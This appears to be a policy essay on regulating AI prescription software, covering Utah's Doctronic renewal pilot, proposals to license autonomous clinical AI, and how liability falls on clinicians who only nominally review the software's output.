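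Physicians can disagree with the software without patients being harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. The rate of agreement among physicians is the right baseline, and the state now expects companies to publish it.

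A high rate of agreement would not reveal errors in the information the software gathered, because the physicians judged each renewal on that information. If the software failed to ask about black stools, or the patient misunderstood the question, the reviewer would see a clean history and agree, and so would a second reviewer. Measuring these errors would take a second, independent interview with some of the patients, which none of the Doctronic benchmarks requires.

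Checking a resident's work provides evidence only about that resident, whereas checking 250 renewals provides evidence about every copy of the software, so the review is well worth the effort. But a company can change the software overnight. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that vendors may make significant changes after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Under the trainee model, a substantial update should return the software at least partway to full review.

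Bressman, who proposed the residency, criticizes Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), objecting that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after launch. Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. The office replies in its FAQ that applicants only propose benchmarks, which the office and the regulating agency must approve after hearing from clinical reviewers.

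### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board learned of Doctronic's pilot after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, such as when someone on a blood thinner develops a stomach ulcer.

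The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the software's questions cover the things the board listed. It described the board's role as advisory and invited the board to review the data. A footnote added that the members should have raised the matter in a public meeting.

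The state's reply defends the pilot's first phase, which is ordinary per-case review with a machine taking the history, but the board was worried about the later phases. On those, the state could say only that the software would have to prove itself first, which restates the staged theory. The board's argument, however, goes too far in the other direction. As the state has pointed out, many doctors' offices renew prescriptions in batches with little individual reassessment. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber.

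A narrower version of the objection is that the software may lack important medical information. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether a hospital stopped the drug last month or the patient's kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic handles. It nonetheless decided against requiring the full health record. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share it or book a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they declined. The office argued that a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot was for, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

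The access argument is serious. The office's claim that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most is weaker, because the list included metformin and levothyroxine, the standard thyroid drug. The same memorandum cites kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as examples of what a full record adds. The office also relied on physicians' review of every renewal, which is the safeguard the agreement is designed to remove.

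The board did get changes on individual drugs. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, came off the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office proposed screening questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at about 90 days, physician review twice a year, and current laboratory values on file. Under those conditions the software would do little more than handle refills between appointments, and a cautious doctor might have set the same conditions from the start.

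The memorandum also addressed Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company was asking patients to waive remedies that the state had left intact. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure against it or self-insure. The board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

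### Federal law

Law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and oncologist Ravi Parikh have argued that a state waiver does not settle whether software like Doctronic's complies with federal law on devices and prescribing. The Utah office agrees on that point, as it maintains that its agreements apply only to state rules. The two sides disagree about what federal law requires in the meantime.

Bressman reads the FDA's guidance as making refill software a medical device, which would ordinarily bring it under the agency's authority. Doctronic treats its product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January the agency declined to comment on the programme, calling it outside its purview. By July a spokesperson would confirm only that it had authorised no AI chatbots. Zach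 Boyd, who runs Utah's office, has described the state's philosophy as taking care of its own side and leaving the FDA to work out the rest. The FDA's silence makes enforcement unlikely for now, but it is not permission, and a later administration could take a different view.

The prescribing rule has had less attention and may be harder to get round. Under section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. The states decide who holds a licence, so a state could perhaps let software meet this requirement by licensing it, as some bills propose. Utah has instead promised not to punish unlicensed practice, which leaves the software unlicensed.

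Whether a renewal is valid under federal law therefore depends on the physician named on it. The first phase raises little difficulty because the physician has approved the renewal. In the later phases, the state says physicians approve refills "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". This is the standing-order theory, and the flu clinic shows that it can be valid under American law. But the physician at the flu clinic wrote down who should get the vaccine and answered to her board for the result. The Doctronic agreement authorises the company to renew prescriptions "using its artificial intelligence technology", and shields a clinician who contributes only a name. A court could fairly doubt that this clinician had prescribed the drug.

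If no licensed practitioner issued the prescription, the pharmacist is exposed to liability, because federal law treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded. Utah cannot waive that rule.

Another federal statute, the Ryan Haight Act, generally requires an in-person examination before anyone prescribes a controlled substance over the internet. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) warns companies not to assume that a state pilot resolves questions under the Act. The Act does not affect Utah's current pilots, which all exclude controlled substances, but it would limit any attempt to extend them to controlled drugs for ADHD or severe pain.

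Bressman also points to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and infers that the law is unsettled until it passes. That is probably right, though legislators sometimes introduce bills to remove a doubt, not because existing law forbids something. It would be safer for Utah to have physicians write and sign the renewal criteria for each drug and answer to the Division of Professional Licensing for them. That would mean giving up the shield for named prescribers, and Doctronic might then find it harder to recruit them.

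## The case for licensing the AI service itself

Utah requires a physician's name on each prescription, even in the later phases of its pilots, when no physician will decide whether to renew it. Some doctors and policy advocates would drop that requirement and have a government agency license the AI service itself, roughly as it licenses a doctor. Once the service had been shown to perform as well as a clinician, nobody would have to direct its decisions in individual cases.

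Most proposals to license the AI service itself begin with a supervised period, so at first they resemble Utah's pilots. They differ from the pilots in who ends up responsible for the software. According to Holland & Knight, even states that let AI deliver care expect licensed humans to remain accountable for it. Under a licence for the service, the company running it would take over most of that responsibility.

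### Does review cap the supply of care?

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made the case for licensing the AI service itself in JAMA in April 2026. According to the extract in Hodges' *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they argue that the shortage of doctors creates an urgent demand for "autonomous clinical AI", meaning agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review".

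Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can help existing doctors see more patients, but that this gain is "capped by clinician supply" and the higher patient load may worsen burnout. According to Bergman, the only way to actually expand capacity is to let software handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision.

AI that works under a doctor's review could also ease the doctor shortage. If a visit takes a doctor 20 minutes and reviewing the software's work on the same patient takes five, the doctor can handle four times as many patients, though review time still limits the total. The projected shortfall is tens of thousands of doctors in a country with roughly a million, so on paper a productivity gain of less than 10% would cover it. Doctors can also review cases remotely, which helps rural clinics that have lost their doctors.

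The argument is stronger when we consider what the five minutes of review are for. Skimming a summary catches few errors, while interviewing the patient again catches more but saves the doctor no time. If useful review has to be slow, the cap is low and Bergman is closer to right.

Others think a doctor's involvement may make care worse. In August 2026, Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in JAMA that AI alone is likely to beat both physicians and physicians working with AI at "cognitive medical functions", such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, so both have money at stake.

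Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, disputes Wachter's prediction that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Wachter nonetheless co-wrote the licensing proposal. The prediction is compatible with supporting a licence, because a patient may reasonably prefer AI-only care now to seeing a doctor weeks later. On this reasoning, though, the case for the licence depends on the shortage.

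### A federal licence

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. In Bergman's example, a model that provides primary care at a rural health centre would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision at the clinic, with clinicians reviewing a set number of cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, and the licence would have to be renewed every year or two.

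The exams would probably exclude few serious applicants, since leading models already do very well on them. The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the safety. As with Utah's 250 renewals, this raises the question of how many cases are enough. Bergman's example is a modest licence under which the software might take histories and recommend next steps, "but not prescribe without a clinician". Doctronic's agreement with Utah already goes further on paper.

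Bergman wants the federal certificate to bind the states and would discourage them from certifying clinical competence themselves. States would keep control of matters such as supervision, enforcement and coverage. A related opinion piece, which Penn LDI (2026) reprinted in part, called the backlash against Doctronic "predictable, and avoidable" and blamed it on a patchwork of state rules and an FDA process designed for static products.

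### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, thinks states should issue the licences now. It released version 2.0 of its AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures, on 17 August 2026 and version 2.1 on 25 September. The physician Azra Bihorac describes version 2.1 in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), and that account matches the August text, Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), on the main terms.

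Under the act, a state would license companies as a new type of provider, which Cicero calls an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The licence specifies how independently the company's software may act. "Supervised Autonomous AI" may carry out a diagnosis or treatment plan under a licensed human "who retains intervening ability". The supervisor need not have looked at the case, so the arrangement is live oversight at most. California's AB 1979 would probably treat it as software independently performing a licensed function.

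"Fully Autonomous AI" may assess urgency, diagnose, treat and prescribe drugs without a human supervising each case. The patient must first acknowledge that the service has no routine human oversight.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on the software's role and the patient's condition:

| Condition | Software advises | Software acts under supervision | Software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
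| Preventive care | No licence | Licence only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Licence if the advice replaces a clinician's judgment | Licence | Licence |

The first column weakens one of the Cicero Institute's main arguments for the act. In its summary of the act, the institute complains that consumer apps are flooding the market "with zero oversight" and promises to bring AI "inside the regulatory tent". But the act counts software that advises patients directly as advisory if the patient decides what to do, so an app that suggests what people with diabetes should consider would need no licence.

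Every new applicant starts with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years, although the state may convert it to a full licence sooner if the data are good enough. During this time the state may, but need not, cap the number of patients, limit the service to certain conditions or areas, or require physicians to review a set number of cases.

The caps on numbers and area also have a large exception. With a physician's referral or attestation and the patient's consent, the company may treat anyone in the state who has a life-threatening illness or several chronic ones, lives in an area short of health professionals, or cannot get timely care from a human. The exception follows from the argument about access, but it means the limits on an unproven service are loosest for some of the sickest patients.

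The state has 30 days to check whether an application is complete, then 90 days to decide on it, or 120 if the project needs a full research ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once an official swears that the company meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements.

The automatic licence is less risky than it sounds because it lasts only 90 days, or until the state decides if that is sooner, and a company cannot get a full licence by default. Still, a company could treat patients for up to three months based on its own sworn statements, and a state office that has not had time to read the application is unlikely to have set any limits on the service.

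To get a full licence, the service must do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The phrase comes from malpractice law, where it sets the minimum care a patient is entitled to. Under Bergman's exams, the service would instead need a median score. Courts apply the malpractice standard to one patient at a time, so a regulator would also have to translate it into error rates. For many tasks, nobody has measured how often prudent doctors are wrong.

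Raising the standard later would be hard. Any rule or benchmark that materially restricts these companies, or adds a material barrier to entry, needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, plus written findings that it is the least restrictive way to address a proven risk. Any four members can block such a rule, while loosening a rule does not require six votes. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at will. Four are clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI or ethics.

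While a company holds a provisional licence and substantially complies with the act, patients who sue it can recover only a limited sum for non-economic harm, such as pain or disfigurement. Cicero leaves each state to set the amount. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients can still recover all their lost earnings and medical costs. Many states already cap non-economic damages against doctors, so the clause might change little there. Elsewhere, it would most affect children and retired people, who have few earnings to lose.

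A company whose software acts, with or without supervision, must appoint a physician as medical director to oversee the software's clinical scope, safety protocols and rules for referring patients to humans. Holding that post does not "by itself" amount to practising medicine on the software's patients, and it creates no "per-se professional liability" for the software's outputs. But a director who approved a plainly dangerous protocol could probably still be sued.

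It is more doubtful that a licensing board could discipline the physician. No other state board may discipline anyone in a way that restricts participation in a licensed service. Boards keep their power over physicians' "independent professional conduct", but it is unclear whether that includes writing a careless protocol for the software. The restriction on discipline did not protect the physician who signed the flu clinic's standing order.

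### What legislators have done with it

Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of Cicero's bill in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Iowa bill, House Study Bill 766, used Cicero's term for the new provider and much of Cicero's wording.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators that circulates model bills, posted a member's draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is almost word for word the same as Cicero's August text, including the 90-day default, the damages cap and the protection for medical directors. Such drafts become official ALEC policy only if its task force members vote for them and the legislators on its board approve.

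The Cicero Institute also softened its own text during the year. The January version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, set up an independent board and described the new provider as "capable of practicing medicine". By August the board was only advisory, an official in the state's licensing division made the decisions, and the statement of purpose no longer mentioned practising medicine.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). It would amend section 503(b), the rule that makes Utah's later phases doubtful, so that software could count as a licensed practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had cleared, approved or authorised it. The bill appears to have stalled, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session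 ends in early January 2027.

Even if it passed, it would not help many of the companies Cicero wants to help. Cicero's main class of licence is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance, and the Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* promotes the act as a way to deploy them "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances".

Without the federal bill, a company with a Cicero licence would be in a somewhat better position than Doctronic, because it would hold a licence. But section 503(b) requires a practitioner licensed "to administer" the drug, while Cicero's act lets the company order drugs and leaves administering them to people whom other state laws authorise. A pharmacist would therefore have reason to hesitate before filling the company's orders.

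Funding is another limit. The act does not make these companies eligible for Medicare, and it bars states from claiming federal Medicaid funds for their services until CMS agrees. Most older Americans, who need the most care, would have to pay for the service themselves or find another insurer to cover it.

### Who answers for a mistake

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a practitioner. In June 2026 its House of Delegates resolved that AI tools should "be used at the direction of the treating physician" (Awesome Capital, *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026). The AMA's October framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote explains that this means authorising a system for a defined clinical function, "not licensure to practice medicine". In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

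Cicero's August text could arguably comply with the letter of that policy, since it licenses a company as a new type of provider and never calls it a physician. The licence is also narrower than a doctor's, covering only what the company's software has been validated to do. In practice, though, the AMA's approach lets a hospital or practice decide what the software may do and narrow its role. Cicero's text gives the company its own authority to treat patients and order drugs, and the medical board cannot limit doctors' reliance on it.

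The AMA's reasons for drawing the line where it does are not always clear. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the JAMA article's claims by doubting that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. That may well be right, but it is an awkward argument for the AMA to make, because if such a task is not medicine, a company needs no physician to direct it.

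Bihorac has a better objection. A board can examine a licensed physician, discipline them and ask them to explain a choice, but Cicero's licence applies to a company, software makes the decision, and the act shields the one physician involved. Supporters can answer some of these three complaints better than others.

The patient might be better off when seeking compensation. The act creates a provider–patient relationship between the company and anyone who reasonably relies on its service, so the company owes a duty of care and can be sued for breaching it. The patient would not have to work out which nurse or doctor was to blame. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA itself adopted a similar policy in November, which holds that the vendor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

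Cicero also requires malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. It exaggerates in saying that patients harmed by consumer apps have no such recourse, since Holland & Knight reports that families settled five lawsuits over chatbots in January 2026. The act's example of coverage is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which is typical for a single doctor. The act also tells companies to take their number of patients into account. They would need to, because a software fault may harm every patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas a doctor's mistakes are mostly separate events. Three claims at the $1 million limit would use up the total coverage.

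The state can discipline the company by fining it or revoking its licence. Revocation would stop every copy of the software at once, which is a more powerful sanction than any medical board has. But a state that licensed the service because a county had no doctors would find it hard to shut the service down, and the company would know that.

Explanation is the weakest point. The act requires companies to keep a record of each version of their software for two years so that auditors can "replay" the decision in a patient's case, which could be more reliable than a doctor's memory. However, the requirement exempts components that the company cannot access, explicitly including other firms' general-purpose large language models. Many of the likeliest applicants would build on those models, so auditors might be unable to replay decisions about their patients.

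Supporters can reply that outcomes matter more than explanations, and that nobody demands an explanation of how a drug works if trials show that it does. That argument holds only if someone measures the outcomes and lets others check them. Licensed companies must submit annual performance reports, and the state may audit them, but the act does not require independent measurement or publication of the results. Utah has licensed no software, but it already expects its pilot companies to publish some of their figures.

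## The case that direction is often nominal and shifts blame

Nurses' unions, the AMA and Utah's officials disagree about how closely clinicians should supervise software, but they all expect a supervising clinician to have some influence on what happens to the patient. Some legal scholars and many clinicians doubt that supervisors always do. They argue that a law can put a human in charge of a decision without changing who makes it, and that its main effect is then to change who gets blamed. In such cases review is nominal, because the clinician formally approves an output without the time, information or power to change it.

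The nurse who tapped "accept" on the surgical ward is a mild example, since she could have gone to the bedside. The critics worry more about clinicians who could not have done anything useful.

### The human as crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human can protect the system by taking the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent.

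One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed. They then cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts blamed operator error, although the panel's design made the mistake easy to make. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

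The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts tended to look no further than those mistakes. Both groups were at the controls. Doctors who sign off on software's output are further from the events, so her argument should apply at least as well to them.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes nine roles for the human in an automated system, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the system down, protecting people's dignity and bearing liability. Lawmakers often require a human without choosing among these roles, even though the roles have different requirements. A clinician needs time and information to correct errors, but only has to be identifiable and insured to bear liability. A statute that requires only a clinician's approval therefore gives patients someone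 to sue but does not ensure that the clinician can correct errors.

### What real direction would take

For a clinician to direct a decision in more than name, she would need at least:

- enough time to look at the patient's case as well as the software's output
- a basis she can understand, including what the software knew and how sure it was
- the skill to judge this kind of case without the software
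- the power to change the result before it reaches the patient
- no penalty for using that power, whether in pay, workload or discipline

A review that fails just one condition can be nominal. A doctor who has an hour for each case but cannot refuse the output is not directing the decision, and neither is one who can refuse any output but sees only a green tick.

Suppose a family doctor works for a telehealth company. Its software interviews patients who want their prescriptions renewed and puts each request in a queue for her approval. She must clear 200 requests an hour, which gives her 18 seconds for each.

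A doctor who reviews 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to read the drug, the dose and a short summary, but not to open a medical record. If ten requests look odd and she spends five minutes on each, she has about three seconds for each of the other 190. She can read in the summary that the software found no contraindications, but she can't see which questions it asked or that the patient's last kidney test was three years ago. Any family doctor can judge a statin renewal, but she may know little about an unusual epilepsy drug. If she returns a request, it goes to a colleague who also has 18 seconds. The company pays her per approval, so she earns less when she takes longer.

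She fails every condition on the list, at least for some patients. The company might answer, as Utah's officials have, that doctors' offices also renew prescriptions in batches. But an office doctor usually knows the patient or can check their record. And if 190 of the 200 requests need no judgment, her approval adds nothing to them.

The company could use the same hour better by having the software send her only the ten doubtful requests, with six minutes for each. She would then really direct those ten. Nobody could claim that she directed the other 190, which would be the work of whoever decided what the software may handle alone, much as the college physician directed the flu clinic by writing the order. That person should answer for them. Under the original arrangement she answers for all 200, and if a patient is harmed, the record will show that she approved the renewal at 8.42 in the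 evening. (Patients have already sued insurers whose doctors signed refusals in batches.)

### How prescribers would divide the blame

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Most of the clinicians worked in a single university hospital system, and 86% already used AI at work.

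The respondents read four short scenarios in which an AI agent prescribes a new drug and the patient has a serious adverse reaction. In two of them, the agent neither reported its confidence nor sent the case for review. In the other two, it did both, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Within each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one scenario and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the developer, the regulator that cleared the agent, the health system, the clinician and the patient.

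On average, respondents held the organisations more responsible than the individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest where a clinician had agreed with an agent that reported low confidence. But the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents always held least responsible, so it understates how responsible they held the clinician. The researchers' chart caption also makes an exception for cases that the agent escalated. These clinicians therefore did not excuse a colleague who had reviewed the case.

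Respondents gave the reviewing clinician slightly less responsibility, by 0.16 points, when the agent had been highly confident. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly make a judgment under uncertainty. Alternatively, respondents may think confident software partly excuses a clinician who goes along with it, which would reward the deference that review should prevent. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. They also can't show whether disclosure or review mattered, because the survey always varied the two together.

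The study also did not cover the doctor with 18 seconds. The clinicians in its scenarios had considered the case well enough to write down their reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether respondents would accept as much responsibility if they had less time than they wanted.

The rest of the survey supports the critics more directly. Two-thirds of respondents would not let AI prescribe unless it stopped and handed over cases when its calibrated confidence fell below a set level. ("Calibrated" means that when the software reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time.) Only 5% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting that level, while about 60% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. Preferences also depended on why the software was unsure, with 71% wanting to see the competing options when the evidence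 left several treatments open, and 47% wanting no recommendation when the software had seen too few similar patients.

Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was at most 5% for new drugs, but reached 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, a use close to what Utah is testing. The researchers acknowledge that people who dislike the idea may have been more likely to respond. The main worry in the comments was that liability would fall on clinicians by default. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

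LaRocco and colleagues think that software with the safeguards they propose would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous agent. If they are right, even a prescribing system safe enough to run alone would be supervised most of the time.

### Who would pay

An injured patient in the telehealth example could sue three parties, and the doctor's approval affects each claim differently.

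| Defendant | Usual claim | What the doctor's approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She approved a renewal that a careful doctor would have refused | Puts her name on the decision |
| Telehealth company | It answers for its employee's carelessness, and for setting an unsafe pace | Little if it employs her, more if she is a contractor |
| Developer | The software was defective, or came with too little warning of its limits | Lets the developer argue that a doctor stood between the software and the patient |

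The developer has the most to gain from the doctor's approval. For drugs and prescription devices, American courts usually let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on the important information to the patient. It is unsettled how far this rule covers clinical AI, but a developer has reason to want a doctor in the process, however briefly.

The AMA wants liability to follow control. Its October framework on agentic AI took that approach, and a later AMA framework on liability called for "clear accountability". Curtis, a panellist quoted in Medical Economics, said the association has long held that whoever is best placed to manage the risks of poor AI performance should carry the liability. But Curtis added that the prevailing sentiment is that physicians who engage with AI are ultimately responsible for its outcomes.

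The AMA's November policy would make vendors liable for defective products. According to NewsBreak, the AMA will also seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. The Russian news site Вести.ru, citing Axios, reports that the AMA would hold medical institutions liable if they require their staff to use AI.

The principle that liability should follow control is sound, even though it comes from a physicians' association, which has an interest in moving liability away from physicians. It does not always favour them. The telehealth company controls the doctor's time and the penalty for hesitating. The developer largely controls what she can see on the screen and whether she can change the result. The doctor controls her own attention and whether she takes on work outside her competence. Under this principle, she would bear little liability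 when approving 200 renewals an hour, but a good deal when she had six minutes and the full record.

Limiting developers' liability to "defective" software leaves a gap. Suppose a developer accurately states that its software is wrong 2% of the time. A court may well find that the software is not defective. If the law has also limited the doctor's liability, a patient harmed by one of these errors may be able to sue only the company that chose the software, and only if it chose carelessly.

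### AB 2575

California came close to writing part of this into law. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, Assembly member Liz Ortega's companion bill to AB 1979, on 30 September 2026. AB 2575 would have changed companies' liability and their staff's rights.

The liability clause in the June text of the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026) barred anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that courts treat as so independent of a defendant's mistake that the defendant no longer has to pay. Defendants could still dispute that the software caused the injury or that the harm was foreseeable, and they could argue that the clinician shared the fault.

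According to the digests in CalMatters, California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, however, a company can still try to blame the nurse who didn't stop the AI.

The clause would probably have changed fewer verdicts than its supporters hoped. American courts do not usually treat a later careless act as superseding if the defendant should have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a busy nurse will accept an alert. Clinicians face a bigger risk from juries dividing fault by percentages, a practice the bill did not change. In California each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and other non-economic harm, so a developer pays less of those damages for every point of fault that a jury moves to the nurse. The June text also did not address contracts that require a hospital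 to cover a developer's losses. The clause would have helped mainly by stopping companies from using the superseding-cause argument to escape a case before a jury could divide the blame.

The employment clause would have barred an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding the software or relying on it. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes this as a ban on adverse action against the worker "even when a patient is harmed". That is somewhat unfair, because the June text kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, and a hospital that disciplined a nurse for a careless assessment would not have been acting solely on her override. But the override and the careless assessment will often be the same event, so it would have been hard to tell which one the hospital had punished.

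Newsom had a similar concern. According to Holland & Knight, he called the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the state labor commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Neither reason applies to the liability clause, which legislators could reintroduce on its own.

Legislators had already removed a third provision from the bill. An early draft would have required hospitals to tell clinicians about new software, and that they could override it, 90 days before using it on patients. By June this had shrunk to a right to ask for a list of the systems in use and a summary of each one's purpose, limits and testing. The later digests omit that right too. The final bill would have protected a nurse who overrode the software, but would not have helped her judge when to override it.

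The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition's letter to state senators, maintained that health care providers use AI only to assist with care and never to make care decisions. This is accurate for many tools, but it also affects liability, because if software only assists, the clinician made every decision herself, even those she had 18 seconds to consider.

### Whether blame makes people check

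The best defence of keeping a clinician answerable is that someone who could lose her licence over a mistake has a reason to look for it. This applies to some extent even in the telehealth example, where the doctor can't check 200 requests an hour but can refuse the job. If enough doctors refused, the company would have to slow the queue or pay the extra compensation the survey respondent wanted. The patient also benefits from having an insured doctor to sue, since a claim against a developer may first require years of argument about whether software is a product.

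For blame to work this way, doctors must know their legal risk and be able to turn work down. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, review earlier research that casts doubt on the first requirement. This research found that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that changes in the law do little to change how they perceive it. Fear of malpractice suits leads them to order extra tests and refer more patients to specialists, which raises costs without clearly improving care.

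Mansi and Riedl also interviewed ten physicians, who imagined choosing a drug dose in a large hospital with the help of an AI system. The physicians still regarded their own clinical judgment as the best protection for patients and for themselves, but they worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI under time pressure. Ten people's reactions to an imaginary system are weak evidence, but they suggest that doctors can fear liability and still expect to defer. The researchers add that a doctor who expects blame for disregarding the AI may hesitate to use her own judgment, while one who expects blame whatever she does may ignore the AI. Liability doesn't produce the careful checking that its defenders hope for in either case.

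Blaming the clinician also gives others less reason to improve the system. If doctors' insurers pay for the software's errors, the developer hears complaints but has no financial reason to slow the queue. Utah's shield for Doctronic's named prescribers creates a different problem by leaving the doctor's name on the prescription while removing one of the doctor's reasons to check it. Relieving a nominal reviewer of responsibility makes sense only if someone who controls the system takes it on.

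### Overriding software that is usually right

Besides accepting a bad output, a clinician can reject a good one, and wrongful rejection will become the more common error as software improves.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same, but the researchers varied what the AI had found. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient. When it had caught the bleed, about 73% did. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. The radiologist did not fare clearly better when the AI had agreed than when no AI was used.

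In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from about 73% to about 49% when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. This leniency toward the radiologist is a little odd, because a report of a brain bleed from software that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again.

Participants read short written cases and decided without expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real radiologists would lose in court. The differences between conditions are more informative, and they put pressure on radiologists to agree with every alert, which would lead to unnecessary scans for patients. Even a hospital that never punished overrides could not fully protect its staff from being penalised for them.

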